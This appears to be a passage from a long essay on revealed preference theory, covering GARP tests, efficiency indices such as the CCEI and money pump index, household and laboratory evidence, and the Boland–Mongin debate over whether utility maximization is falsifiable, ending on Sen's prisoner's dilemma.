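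These two purchases also limit what she can buy on a third day if her preferences stay the same. Suppose coffee and tea both cost $1 and she spends $5. She could buy Monday's basket again, so whatever she buys is revealed to be at least as good. But any $5 basket with less than one tea would have cost less than the $6 she spent on Monday, when she chose Monday's basket instead. GARP therefore predicts that she will buy at least one tea. Crawford and De Rock use the same reasoning to forecast purchases from new budgets, and each new observation can narrow the range of possible purchases.

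Many other utility functions fit the same receipts, so we can't assume that *U* describes the customer's actual preferences. Fostel and colleagues show that if every basket she bought was too expensive on all the other days, then for any ranking of those baskets, some utility function fits the receipts and produces that ranking.

### Continuity, concavity and smoothness

Afriat's theorem shows that if a locally non-satiated utility function fits a finite list of choices from ordinary budgets, then so does one that is also continuous and concave. Such a list therefore can't refute continuity or concavity unless it also refutes non-satiated maximization. Polisson and Renou, in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, call the result about concavity one of the theorem's "more curious features".

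Concavity can't be tested here because budget lines are straight. Suppose the customer dislikes mixing her drinks, and her utility is the larger of her two quantities, coffee or tea. This function is not concave, since half a cup of each gives her less utility than a full cup of either. She spends all her money on whichever drink is cheaper. Someone whose utility is the total number of drinks, which is a concave function, could do the same, so we can never tell from her purchases which of the two functions she has.

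Other kinds of menu can test whether her utility function is concave. Suppose the café offers her a full coffee or a tray with 0.6 of a coffee and 0.6 of a tea, and the next day a full tea or the same tray. She takes the full cup both times. If her utility function were concave, half a coffee and half a tea would be at least as good as the worse of the two full cups. The tray has more of both drinks, so if more is better, she would prefer it to that cup and wouldn't have rejected it both times. Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that budgets that aren't straight make this kind of preference for mixtures testable.

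Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that continuity conditions have no content for finite collections of options, so only an infinite list of choices can violate them. Dziewulski and colleagues adapt an example from Philip Reny. When coffee and tea each cost $1, a customer buys one coffee. At other prices she buys an endless series of baskets that approach a single tea, each revealed better than the one before and all revealed better than the coffee. If her utility is continuous, the single tea must be better than the coffee, but she bought the coffee when the tea cost the same. Her purchases satisfy GARP, so an increasing utility function fits them, but no continuous one does.

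A finite list of purchases can, however, rule out every differentiable increasing utility function. If a consumer buys one coffee and one tea when coffee is twice the price of tea, and buys the same basket when tea is twice the price of coffee, her choices satisfy GARP and SARP. But her indifference curve must have a kink at that basket, because a smooth curve has only one slope there and cannot match both price ratios.

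### Purchases that always pass

A single purchase can't violate any of the axioms, because there is no other purchase for it to conflict with. Crawford and De Rock graph this case and show that very different indifference curves are consistent with it. They acknowledge that it illustrates the complaint that revealed preference rules nothing out.

More receipts can't reveal a violation if the budget lines never meet. For any two budgets, one then lies entirely inside the other, and whatever the customer buys with the larger budget would be too expensive under the smaller one. A basket bought with a larger budget can be revealed preferred to one bought with a smaller budget, but never the reverse, so the preferences can't form a cycle. A customer whose spending rises every year while prices stay the same will satisfy GARP even if she picks her baskets at random.

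### Narrower theories forbid more

Economists often assume more about utility than Afriat's theorem requires. They commonly assume, for example, that utility is homothetic, which means that the proportions in which a consumer buys goods depend on prices but not on income. The Cobb-Douglas utility function has this property.

Doubling the second purchase in the two conflicting receipts shows what the assumption adds. At $1 for coffee and $2 for tea, the customer buys one coffee and two teas. At $2 for coffee and $1 for tea, she buys four coffees and two teas for $10. The larger basket would have cost $8 on the first day, when she spent $5, so GARP holds. But if her utility is homothetic, two coffees and one tea would have been a best basket for $5 on the second day, which brings back the original conflict.

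An extra assumption does not always rule out more purchases. Under quasi-homothetic utility, a consumer's spending on each good follows a straight line as income rises, but the line need not pass through the origin. Crawford and De Rock report that this assumption adds nothing to GARP unless some of the observed sets of prices are proportional to each other.

Expected utility adds a good deal. Suppose the customer buys tickets that pay $1 if it rains on Saturday and others that pay $1 if it is sunny:

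| Day | Rain ticket | Sun ticket | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 60¢ | 30¢ | 8 rain, 6 sun |
| Tuesday | 30¢ | 60¢ | 2 rain, 3 sun |

Her choices satisfy GARP, because she could not have afforded Monday's tickets with what she spent on Tuesday. Subjective expected utility theory also requires her to have one set of probabilities for the weather and one utility function for money, and to maximize the expected utility of her payout. Suppose the utility function is concave, so each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the last, and that she learned nothing about the weather between the two days.

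On Monday she arranged to have more money if it rained than if it was sunny, so an extra dollar was worth no more to her in the rain. She still paid twice as much for rain tickets as for sun tickets, so she must have thought rain at least twice as likely as sun. By the same reasoning, she must have thought sun at least twice as likely as rain on Tuesday, so no single set of probabilities fits both purchases.

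Echenique and Saito turned this kind of reasoning into a general axiom. We pair payouts from anywhere in the data, with the larger one first, so that each kind of weather and each purchase appears first as often as second. This cancels her probabilities and the value of a dollar on each day, neither of which we can observe. For each pair, we divide the ticket price for the larger payout by the price for the smaller one. The axiom requires the product of these ratios to be at most 1. Here the pairs are Monday's 8 and 6 and Tuesday's 3 and 2, and the product is (60/30) × (60/30) = 4.

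They proved that a finite list of such purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when some set of probabilities and some concave, strictly increasing utility function account for it. A computer can check this efficiently with linear programming. Their result covers only concave utility. Polisson and Quah developed a test without that restriction, but it involves nonlinear inequalities, and Echenique and Saito say there is no known efficient method for deciding whether those have a solution.

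A weaker theory allows money to have a different utility function in each kind of weather, and adds the two utilities together. It can account for the customer's tickets, but it still forbids some purchases that GARP allows. Suppose each day's prices are the same as before, but she buys four rain tickets and one sun ticket on Monday, and three rain tickets and five sun tickets on Tuesday. At Monday's prices, she couldn't have afforded Tuesday's tickets with what she spent that day, so GARP holds. But the weaker theory leads to a contradiction. On Tuesday she bought fewer rain tickets at half the price, so a dollar of spending money must have become at least twice as valuable to her. She also bought more sun tickets at double the price, so it must have become at most half as valuable.

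## How strict are the tests, and do people pass them?

In his 1982 paper, Hal Varian ran the GARP test on postwar American consumption and found no violations. This was weak evidence for utility maximization because Americans' spending had grown faster than relative prices had changed, and under those conditions almost any purchases satisfy GARP.

Two budgets can't produce a violation if one lies inside the other, which can happen even when prices change. If tea goes up by 4 per cent in a year, coffee stays the same and a customer's budget grows by 5 per cent, she can still afford everything she could afford last year. This holds whenever spending grows by a larger percentage than any price. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, point out that incomes typically vary much more than prices in cross-sectional surveys, so budgets tend to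 be nested there too.

A test can also lose its content if the economist doesn't see everything the customer buys. Crawford and De Rock report a 1988 proof by Varian that if all the prices or all the quantities of even one good are missing, they can always be filled in so that the purchases pass. Shopping records never cover everything a household buys, so economists assume separability, meaning here that a household's ranking of food baskets doesn't depend on what else it buys. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that they are testing maximization and separability together. The borrowed-content charge is partly right about such data, since without separability no record of grocery purchases could conflict with maximization.

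### The random shopper

The power of a revealed preference test is the probability that it would detect someone who doesn't maximize utility. Power depends on what that person does instead. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring it with a shopper who spends her whole budget but picks her basket at random, behaviour that Gary Becker had analysed in 1962.

We can calculate the test's power for the two café budgets that produced the conflicting receipts. If the customer buys *x* coffees and *y* teas, her budget lines are *x* + 2*y* = 5 on the first day and 2*x* + *y* = 5 on the second. They cross where *x* and *y* are both 5/3.

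She could have afforded the first day's basket on the second day if 2*x* + *y* ≤ 5. On the first budget line, *y* = (5 − *x*)/2, so this condition becomes *x* ≤ 5/3. If she picks a random point on that line, *x* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5, so this condition holds with probability 1/3. By the same reasoning, the probability that she could have afforded the second day's basket on the first day is 1/3. She violates GARP only if both are true, which happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so a customer who chooses at random passes eight times out of nine.

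Different prices wouldn't help much. For any two budget lines that cross, let *s* be the share of the first line that lies inside the second budget. The share of the second line that lies inside the first budget is less than 1 − *s*, so the power is less than *s*(1 − *s*), which is at most 1/4. An economist needs more than two budgets to get a powerful test with two goods.

A high pass rate is therefore impressive only if a random shopper would often have failed. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a measure of predictive success that accounts for this, *r* − *a*, where *r* is the share of people who pass and *a* is the share of all possible behaviour that would pass. People who choose at random score about 0. With the two café budgets, *a* is 8/9, so the score can't exceed 1/9 even if every customer passes.

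Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied Selten's measure to data from a large national panel of Spanish households. They wanted to know whether a pass is a success for the theory or a sign that its conditions are "so undemanding that almost anything goes". They concluded that taking *a* into account can radically change how well the theory appears to perform.

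A particular person who passes may still not be a maximizer. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli (2026) note that a finite test can't distinguish a truly consistent person from an inconsistent one who happened to pass. James Andreoni and his colleagues have proposed calculating how much a passing customer's budgets would have to change before her purchases violated GARP. If a small change is enough, the test was sensitive.

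### How bad is a violation?

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, whether a customer fails by ten cents or ten dollars. In 1973 Afriat proposed a way to grade failures, now called the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). We count a basket as revealed worse only if it would have cost no more than some fraction *e* of what the customer spent, rather than whenever she could have afforded it. The CCEI is the largest *e*, up to 1, at which her purchases show no violation of GARP.

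On the two conflicting receipts, the customer spent $5 each day, and the other basket would have cost $4. If *e* is 0.9, the cut-off is $4.50, so each basket is still strictly revealed preferred to the other. If *e* is 0.8, the cut-off is exactly $4, so neither comparison is strict and GARP holds. The CCEI is therefore 0.8.

Echenique and colleagues proposed the money pump index as an alternative. They imagine a trader who knows what the customer will buy. He buys the first day's basket at the second day's prices, for $4, and sells it to her at the first day's prices, for $5. He then buys the second day's basket at the first day's prices and sells it to her at the second day's prices, making another $1. His profit is $2 on her total spending of $10, so the index is 20 per cent. For a longer cycle, we take what she spent each day minus what the next basket in the cycle would have cost that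 day, add up these differences, and divide by her total spending. The trader is hypothetical, and Echenique and colleagues take no position on whether real traders exploit people this way.

The two measures can diverge. Suppose the customer buys the same basket on the first day, but spends her $5 on the second day on two and a half coffees and no tea. That second basket would have cost only $2.50 on the first day, so the trader now makes $3.50 and the money pump index rises to 35 per cent. The CCEI is still 0.8, because an *e* of 0.8 is enough to break one of the two comparisons, which removes the cycle.

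The gap can be extreme when there are ties. Suppose she buys a coffee when coffee and tea cost $1 each and juice costs $2. She buys a tea when tea and juice cost $1 each and coffee costs $2. She buys a juice when juice costs $1, coffee costs 10 cents and tea costs $2. These choices violate GARP, and the trader can extract 90 cents of the $3 she spent. But any *e* below 1 removes the two tied comparisons, so her CCEI is 1, the same as that of a shopper who never violates GARP. Echenique and colleagues construct a similar case in which the trader gets almost all of her money.

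The money pump index is harder to calculate. With 26 receipts there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, and Echenique and colleagues averaged over only the short ones. In a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) proposed using the maximum or minimum instead of the average, since a computer can find those efficiently.

### Does the CCEI measure waste, or rationality?

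Many empirical papers take a CCEI of 0.8 to mean that the consumer wasted 20 per cent of her income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste only makes sense relative to something she could have had for less money. It can't be the utility she was maximizing, since no suitable utility function fits her choices. It can't be the baskets themselves either. In the example with two and a half coffees, which is his with the prices and quantities rescaled, she would have paid $6.50 for both baskets instead of $10 if she had bought each on the other day. That is a saving of 35 per cent, which doesn't match the CCEI.

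Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend a more careful version of the idea. They show that if a consumer's CCEI is 0.8, then under some well-behaved utility function she could never have saved appreciably more than 20 per cent of a day's spending and still reached the same utility. Under every such function, she could have saved about 20 per cent or more on at least one day. They think this is a sensible standard for grocery data, because money saved on groceries can be spent on something else.

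Echenique recommends their wording but doesn't think it justifies the usual talk of wasted income. The original two receipts show why. If the customer really prefers the first basket, her first purchase can be efficient and her second about a dollar too expensive. She would then have wasted about $1 out of $10, or 10 per cent, although her CCEI is 0.8.

Echenique also objects to calling one person more rational than another because her CCEI is higher. He imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two selves, one that spends 90 per cent of the budget on one good (say tea) and one that spends 90 per cent on another (say coffee). Bob's selves take turns, while Alice's tea-loving self does the shopping nine times out of ten. Alice seems much closer to having a single set of preferences, but at the prices Echenique gives them, both have a CCEI of 0.8, because the index depends only on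 the worst conflict and theirs are equally bad. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) uses a measure that adds up the overspending from every period, which would distinguish Alice from Bob.

Echenique also constructs an example with two shoppers, where the one with less stable tastes has the higher CCEI. I'd trust this example less than the first if it stood alone, because it depends on his measuring instability by the distance between the two selves' spending shares.

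The two selves in it buy almost entirely different goods throughout, and the distance grows only because each self concentrates its spending on fewer goods. He concedes that the measure is arbitrary.

### Households at the checkout

Echenique and colleagues tested 494 households in a Midwestern American city, using supermarket scanner records from 1991 to 1993. They grouped each household's food purchases into 26 four-week periods. Because they followed the same households over time, they didn't have to match different people who looked alike. Supermarket prices also change a lot relative to what a household spends on food, so the budgets cross more often.

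In this data, 396 of the 494 households violated GARP. All but one of those also violated WARP, so checking cycles of three or four purchases identified only one more household than comparing purchases two at a time.

They then replaced each household's purchases with random ones and found that only three or four of the 494 violated GARP. By Bronars's standard the test had almost no power, yet about 80 per cent of real households failed it. If we use the random pass rate for *a*, Selten's measure comes to about 0.20 − 0.99 = −0.79, so the theory fit real households far worse than random ones.

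A likely reason is that a shopper who divides her money at random among many brands spends a little on each every month. That is close to spending a fixed share on each, as a Cobb-Douglas maximizer does. Real households buy a few brands and switch between them. Echenique and colleagues conclude that random choice is a poor benchmark, but doubt there is an obvious replacement, since there are many ways to be irrational. Crawford and De Rock describe a proposal to draw the random purchases from those that people actually made.

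Most of the violations were small. The average money pump index was about 6 per cent of food spending, or roughly $12.80 a month for a household that spent $213. The researchers checked whether errors in the recorded prices could explain the violations. They had used shelf prices, but some shoppers had paid less with coupons, so they estimated the size of the errors from the variation in coupon discounts. With errors that large, they could not reject maximization for any of the violations. When they assumed errors a fifth as large, they could reject it for about 5 per cent of them.

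The households did what GARP forbids and the economists blamed errors in the data, so a critic might repeat the fitting charge. The economists did at least take the size of the errors from the coupons instead of choosing whatever size would rescue the theory. But they acknowledge that their test rejects maximization too rarely, so its failure to reject here is not strong evidence that these households were maximizing.

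### Experiments

An experimenter can choose budgets that cross. In 1973 Raymond Battalio and his colleagues did this at a psychiatric hospital by changing the prices at a shop where female patients bought goods. Between 5 and 50 per cent of the patients violated the axioms, depending on how the researchers treated recording errors. A patient might also have violated them because her tastes changed from one week to the next.

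Later experimenters avoided this by having each participant make all her choices in one session and then giving her what she had chosen under one budget, picked at random. Since any choice might count, she had a reason to take each one seriously. Reinhard Sippel used this method in 1997 with 42 students, who chose among eight goods under ten budgets, and 24 of them violated GARP.

Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, in *GARP for Kids*, gave children and undergraduates 11 lists of combinations of crisps and fruit juice. Each list had between three and seven combinations, all from a single budget line, so nobody had to do any arithmetic. For comparison, they simulated people who chose at random, but who picked each combination as often as the real participants had:

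| Group | People | No violations | Average violations | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders, about 7 | 31 | 26% | 4.3 | 0.93 |
| Sixth graders, about 11 | 42 | 62% | 2.1 | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates, about 21 | 55 | 65% | 2.0 | 0.94 |
| Simulated random choice | | 2% | 8.3 | 0.75 |

This test was much harder to pass by luck than the one with two café budgets. Subtracting the simulated pass rate from each group's pass rate, a rough version of Selten's measure, gives 0.24 for the second graders, 0.60 for the sixth graders and 0.63 for the undergraduates. Among the sixth graders, those with better mathematics scores did not do significantly better. Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that only a quarter of seven-year-olds can choose rationally, since more of them would have failed a harder test.

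They had first tried the experiment on economics faculty and graduate students. Most knew the theory and wanted to avoid an embarrassing violation, so they picked combinations at the ends of the budget lines, which they knew would satisfy GARP, whether or not they wanted that much juice. Their choices were consistent with utility maximization but were poor evidence of what they liked to eat and drink.

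In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) applied the same test to generosity. Participants divided money between themselves and someone else, and the experimenters varied how much it cost to give the other person a dollar. Of 176 participants, 18 violated GARP at least once. Andreoni and Miller still describe over 98 per cent as consistent, presumably because they disregarded very small violations.

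Economists can always explain unselfish behaviour by adding fairness to the utility function, as critics complain. But once they have assumed that a person cares about her own money and the other person's, her choices can still contradict each other. Most participants' choices did fit such a function, though they could have been generous in ways that none would fit. Someone who keeps everything every time also passes, so a pass does not show that she cares about the other person at all.

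### Consistency and wealth

Most of these experiments used students or schoolchildren, but *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) tested a large panel of Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, a computer drew a random budget line and the participant divided tokens between a blue account and a red one. According to slides by Silverman (2015), one of the researchers, the 1,182 participants had an average CCEI of 0.88 and a median of 0.93. A quarter scored 0.998 or more, and a tenth scored below 0.68.

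The Dutch adults' average is lower than that of the American seven-year-olds, but this doesn't mean that the children were more rational, because scores from experiments with different budgets aren't comparable. The adults made more than twice as many choices, and adding choices to someone's record can lower her CCEI but never raise it.

In the Dutch panel, participants whose consistency score was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. Choi and colleagues controlled for income, education and family structure, and the result changed little when they added past income, risk tolerance and a personality test. This is some reason to think the score reflects something about how people behave outside the laboratory. It doesn't show that inconsistency makes people poorer, because people who are careful with money may also be careful in experiments. Echenique's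 objection applies here too, since this kind of regression treats a given difference in the score as equivalent everywhere on the scale.

The CCEI also may not measure a stable trait. Felix Nitsch and colleagues found in 2022 that the index is highly sensitive to the design of the test, according to *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026). Random noise in the scores would normally weaken their link with wealth, so it probably doesn't explain the Dutch result, but it is a good reason not to judge a person by one score.

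### Predicting the choices of people who fail

Aguiar and Kashaev found that GARP can help predict what people will buy, even if most people fail a demanding test of it. They took Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts time series such as sales or temperatures, and trained it further on the purchases of 50,000 artificial consumers. To create each consumer, a program drew random baskets from a series of budgets and kept a basket only if, together with the earlier ones, it satisfied GARP.

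The test data came from an earlier experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods. Only 20 satisfied GARP. The model received a person's first 35 choices and the prices she would face next, and predicted what she would choose. The extra training reduced the original Chronos-2's average error by 31 per cent for the next choice, and by 17 to 18 per cent over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices. Over ten choices, the predictions improved for 121 people and got worse for 33. The predictions were somewhat more accurate for people with a higher CCEI (correlation 0.46).

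This result would be hard to explain if people's choices had nothing to do with utility maximization, but the experiment doesn't isolate what GARP contributed. The artificial consumers also spent exactly their budgets and tended to buy less of a good when it cost more, as even random shoppers would. Aguiar and Kashaev compare their model with the original one and with random guesses, but not with a model trained on artificial consumers who ignored GARP, so some of the improvement may have come from learning how budgets work.

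## Is the maximization hypothesis unfalsifiable by its logical form?

Lawrence Boland, an economist who writes about the methods of his discipline, argued in 1981 that the maximization hypothesis has a logical form that no evidence can refute. If he is right, none of the tests above could have counted against it. He was responding to two critics of neoclassical economics, the mainstream theory in which people and firms maximize. In his view, they could never prove their claims even if they were right. Herbert Simon thought that people usually stop searching once they find an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Harvey Leibenstein thought that firms often produce less than they could with the workers and machines they have.

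### "For every" and "there is"

Boland's wording of the hypothesis is "For all decision makers there is something they maximize". Dasgupta and colleagues set out his argument in four steps:

1. If a class is infinite, observation can't verify a universal statement about it, such as "all swans are white", or falsify an existential one, such as "there is a black swan".
2. There is no limit to the number of possible decision-makers, so the words "for all" make the hypothesis impossible to verify.
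3. There is no limit to the number of things a person might maximize, so the words "there is" make it impossible to falsify.
4. The hypothesis is therefore neither verifiable nor falsifiable. Boland calls such a statement metaphysical.

Mongin (1986) points out in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?* that this revives an argument the philosopher John Watkins made in the 1950s about what he called all-and-some statements. One example is "for every metal there is an acid that dissolves it". A chemist who has tried a thousand acids on a lump of gold without success hasn't refuted this, because the next one might work. She couldn't verify it by dissolving a thousand metals either. Watkins meant only statements that don't limit where to search. If the statement said the acid was in the next room, she could test it by trying the acids there.

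On Boland's view, Simon was in the same position as the chemist. Simon might show that a manager doesn't maximize profit, but she could still be maximizing sales, free time, or something nobody has thought of.

Boland denied, as Hodgson later did, that this makes the hypothesis a tautology, since it could be false even if nobody could ever show it. In a review of Boland's later book, *The Principles of Economics*, McRae reports that Boland listed the tautology claim among the "lies" its subtitle refers to. Boland therefore defended a version of the fitting charge, but he meant it as a warning to the critics.

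### One cycle against every utility function

Mongin replied that a critic doesn't need to check the possible utility functions one at a time. He fixed the list of options and assumed that we can observe a consumer's preferences from her choices between pairs. Boland's "something" is then a utility function, and the hypothesis becomes that for every consumer, some continuous function represents her preferences.

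This claim is equivalent to four axioms, which require her preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous, and each basket to be at least as good as itself. Continuity is itself an all-and-some condition, and finite data can't refute it. But transitivity is an ordinary universal claim, and evidence against it is also evidence against the four axioms together, and therefore against the claim they are equivalent to.

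Mongin also refuted Boland's claim without relying on this equivalence. Suppose a customer finds coffee strictly better than tea, tea at least as good as juice, and juice at least as good as coffee. A utility function *V* would have to satisfy

*V*(coffee) > *V*(tea) ≥ *V*(juice) ≥ *V*(coffee),

so *V*(coffee) would have to be greater than itself. We did not need to know anything about *V* to reach this contradiction, so it excludes every utility function at once.

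The acids are different because we learn nothing about the next acid when one fails. Mongin discusses an example of Simon's that helps explain this. In a version about tips, a waiter claims that a certain customer always tips the same percentage of the bill. There are infinitely many percentages, but if she leaves $2 on a $10 bill and $2 on a $20 bill, she has ruled out all of them. If the waiter claims only that for every bill there is some percentage that she tips, she can't prove him wrong, because the percentage can be different each time.

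The maximization hypothesis, as Mongin states it, is like the first claim, because one utility function has to account for all of a person's choices. An economist can find a utility function for any single act, as critics say, but the function that fits one act may not fit the next.

Mongin suggested that Watkins's rule might still hold for statements about the existence of individual things, such as acids. The maximization hypothesis is about the existence of a function, and logicians call such statements second-order. We can turn the hypothesis into an ordinary universal claim by giving the unknown function a name.

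Dasgupta and colleagues show that a claim can be falsifiable even if it says "there is" something without identifying it. In their example, someone claims that everybody brought up outside a clinical environment was exposed as a baby to some air pollutant that makes people completely bald by the age of 25. We can't list all the pollutants, but a single thirty-year-old with hair, brought up outside a clinical environment, would refute the claim. Such a claim is falsifiable if it has consequences we can check without finding the unknown thing, and we can't determine that from the words "there is" alone.

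### What finite data can refute

Mongin's cycle must include at least one strict preference. Strict preference is harder to observe than it seems, because a customer whose choices form a cycle may be indifferent among the drinks.

In *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (2010; journal version 2014), Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya work out in general which parts of a theory finite data can refute. A data set in their framework is a finite list of what an observer has recorded, and it can leave many comparisons blank. They define a theory's empirical content as what remains after discarding every claim that no data set could refute. They prove that we can always write this content as a list of prohibitions, each of which rules out a particular combination of observations.

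For preferences, the theory prohibits cases where *x* is at least as good as *y* and *y* is at least as good as *z*, but *x* is not at least as good as *z*. It also prohibits cases where neither of two options is at least as good as the other. To observe either violation, we must be able to record that one option is *not* at least as good as another. If we can never record that, no observation can violate the theory, and Chambers and colleagues conclude that it has no empirical content. Mongin's refutation therefore works only if we can observe strict preference. In shopping data, prices and local non-satiation make this possible.

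Boland is right that one part of the hypothesis can't be tested, namely the claim that people have utility functions and not just preference orderings. Suppose a customer always prefers the basket with more coffee, however small the difference, and considers tea only to break ties. If she can buy any fraction of a drink, no utility function can represent her whole preference ordering. But we could never discover this from a finite list of her choices, because any such list fits some utility function. The claim that people have utility functions therefore has the same empirical content as the claim that they have preference orderings.

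The same framework helps with the borrowed-content charge, because two claims together can rule out something that neither rules out alone. Suppose we can see that some café customers are in a hurry, but can never establish that a customer is *not* in a hurry. The claim that every customer is in a hurry is then unfalsifiable. Now add the claim that no customer in a hurry sits down. Together they imply that no customer sits down, which a single seated customer would refute, even if we can't tell whether she is in a hurry. Chambers and colleagues prove that this happens only if at least one of the claims includes something that data can't refute on its own. So even if maximization has no testable consequences by itself, it may still add some when economists combine it with other assumptions.

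Boland was also right that nobody could finish checking all the utility functions. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2017), in *General revealed preference theory*, make the same point, but they prove that for many theories this check is unnecessary. Their result applies when all of a theory's axioms would be universal if we could observe its hidden part, which here is the customer's ranking. There is then a set of universal tests that involve only what we can observe, and data pass all of them exactly when some hidden ranking fits. Completeness and transitivity are universal axioms about the ranking, and the resulting test is SARP.

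Other theories do not meet this condition. Chambers and colleagues give the example of a theory that every man in an infinite population is matched with exactly one woman. We can't see the matches, but even if we could, the theory would still contain a "there is". The theory would be false if the men and women were infinite sets of different sizes, but no finite data could reveal that. Boland's conclusion would be correct for that theory.

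### Glitch, changed tastes and Boland's reply

In 1983 Bruce Caldwell, who also writes on economic method, agreed with Boland that nobody could falsify the hypothesis, but gave different reasons. One was that it doesn't specify what people maximize, which could be something nobody can identify, such as his example, "glitch." Dasgupta and colleagues answer that this makes no difference, because a customer with a strict cycle of preferences isn't maximizing glitch either.

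Caldwell's other reason is better. When someone's choices violate a revealed preference axiom, an economist can say that her tastes or her information changed between choices. On this view, the tests examine two hypotheses together, that she maximizes utility and that her tastes and information stay the same, and we can't tell from a violation alone which is false.

Dasgupta and colleagues reply that we can define a maximizer as someone whose choices all fit a single ordering. If a customer's tastes change on Tuesday and her choices then contradict Monday's, she is not a maximizer by this definition, so the change in tastes can no longer excuse the contradiction. The definition is legitimate, but it answers Caldwell by making stable tastes part of the hypothesis. Both sides would agree about what she did and disagree only about whether to call it maximizing. The definition also doesn't resolve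 a doubt that Dasgupta and colleagues raise themselves, about which options the customer thought she had.

Boland later replied that his 1981 paper was about how economists use the hypothesis, and that it didn't matter whether the axioms are falsifiable. If a critic claims to have found a person whose utility function violates an axiom, a defender can always assert that the person has another function that doesn't. Boland's question was whether anyone could ever defeat this strategy.

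If a critic shows only that people don't maximize some particular thing, such as money in the ultimatum game, a defender can reply that they maximize something else. That reply fails when a person's choices form a strict cycle, because no utility function fits them. The defender then has to change some other assumption. He can say that the person's tastes changed, that someone recorded a choice wrongly, or that the person's options weren't the ones the observer had in mind.

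Some of these claims can be checked and might turn out to be false. A defender could keep inventing new ones forever, but so could the defender of almost any theory. Boland's reply may well describe what economists do, but it no longer supports his original claim that the hypothesis is unfalsifiable because of its logical form.

### Protection by decision

Karl Popper called moves of this kind immunizing stratagems. *Neoclassical Economics' Immunisation Strategies Against Behavioural Economics* (Ostapiuk 2024) explains that Popper objected strongly to them in Freud's theory, which could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one. But Popper accepted some of them. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that another planet lay further out. Popper thought this was reasonable because they could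 look for the planet, which they later found.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos treated such protection as a normal part of science. In his account, the members of a research programme agree not to give up certain assumptions, which he called the hard core. When a prediction fails, they revise their other assumptions, the protective belt. In the Uranus case, Newton's laws belonged to the hard core and the assumed number of planets to the belt. A hard core is unfalsifiable only because scientists have decided to treat it that way, and they can change their minds. Lakatos judged a programme by whether its revisions led to new predictions that came true.

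In 1972, Spiro Latsis applied this to the neoclassical theory of the firm. He argued that the theory's hard core is the idea that a firm does whatever its situation makes best, so economists can explain the firm's behaviour from costs and market conditions without studying how managers think. The rival programme, which includes Simon's work, explains behaviour by the rules people follow. Langlois (1990), in *Bounded Rationality and Behavioralism*, compares the agent in the rival programme to a robot that follows a rule of thumb, but argues that in practice each programme also uses the other's kind of explanation.

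Economists have often protected maximization in the way that Lakatos described. In 1983, Louis De Alessi answered Leibenstein by arguing that neoclassical theory could account for his findings about inefficient firms if it included property rights and transaction costs. According to Ostapiuk, neoclassical economists responded similarly when behavioural economists found that people have weak wills, limited reasoning and unselfish motives. They allowed utility to include anything, treated limited time, information and mental ability as further constraints, and continued to assume that people optimize. Boland himself complained in *The Foundations of Economic Method* that methodological discussion is irrelevant as long as economists put their theories beyond question.

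Economists haven't protected every part of the theory equally. Expected utility is also an all-and-some claim, and Mongin notes that many writers consider it false. Economists have since developed theories of risk that drop the independence condition but usually keep a preference ordering, so the ordering looks more like part of a hard core than independence does. Ostapiuk acknowledges that economists disagree about whether neoclassical economics has been transformed or only absorbed its critics. In *The Falsifiability of the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis* (1987), Boylan and O'Gorman rejected both Boland's all-and-some reading and Mongin's refutation, and were not convinced by Boland's defence of a metaphysical core.

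In *Economic Dynamics* (1983), Simon complained that disputes about growth and business cycles rested on casual assumptions about how people depart from perfect rationality. He thought only detailed research on how people make decisions could settle them. Such research could also check a defender's excuses, for example by finding whether a customer had learned something new before she switched from coffee to tea.

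Some revisions of the theory, such as adding limited attention, still rule out many patterns of choice. Whether others do depends on how much freedom the economist takes in specifying them. Suppose a customer has three selves who vote on each pair of drinks. One ranks coffee over tea over juice, another tea over juice over coffee, and the third juice over coffee over tea. Coffee beats tea by two votes to one, tea beats juice, and juice beats coffee, so the customer's choices form a cycle even though each self is consistent.

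David McGarvey proved in 1953 that majority voting can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences if there is no limit on the number of voters. An economist who models a person as a group of voting selves can therefore explain any set of choices from pairs by adding enough selves. But Chambers and colleagues prove that if he fixes the number of selves and the voting rule in advance, finite data could refute any claim his theory makes about those choices, provided that we can observe when one option is not at least as good as another.

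## Why did Sen reject the internal consistency of choice?

Boland and his critics argued about whether any evidence could count against maximization. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen was more interested in what a violation of WARP would mean. In stages over twenty years, he came to think that if a guest's choices break WARP, nobody can tell from those choices alone whether she has done anything unreasonable.

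### Prisoners who keep quiet

Sen began by denying that choices always reveal preferences. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he used the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two suspects separately. Each will serve one year if both keep quiet and six years if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Each man cares only about his own sentence, so confessing is better for him whatever the other does.

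If both men live by a code that forbids informing, and each knows that the other does, they keep quiet and serve one year each instead of six. An economist who inferred their preferences from their choices would wrongly conclude that each man prefers a year in prison to going free. In *Conclusion*, Peacock uses Sen's phrase for this, acting on an "as-if" ranking. The men act as if they had different preferences, and this leaves both better off by their actual preferences.

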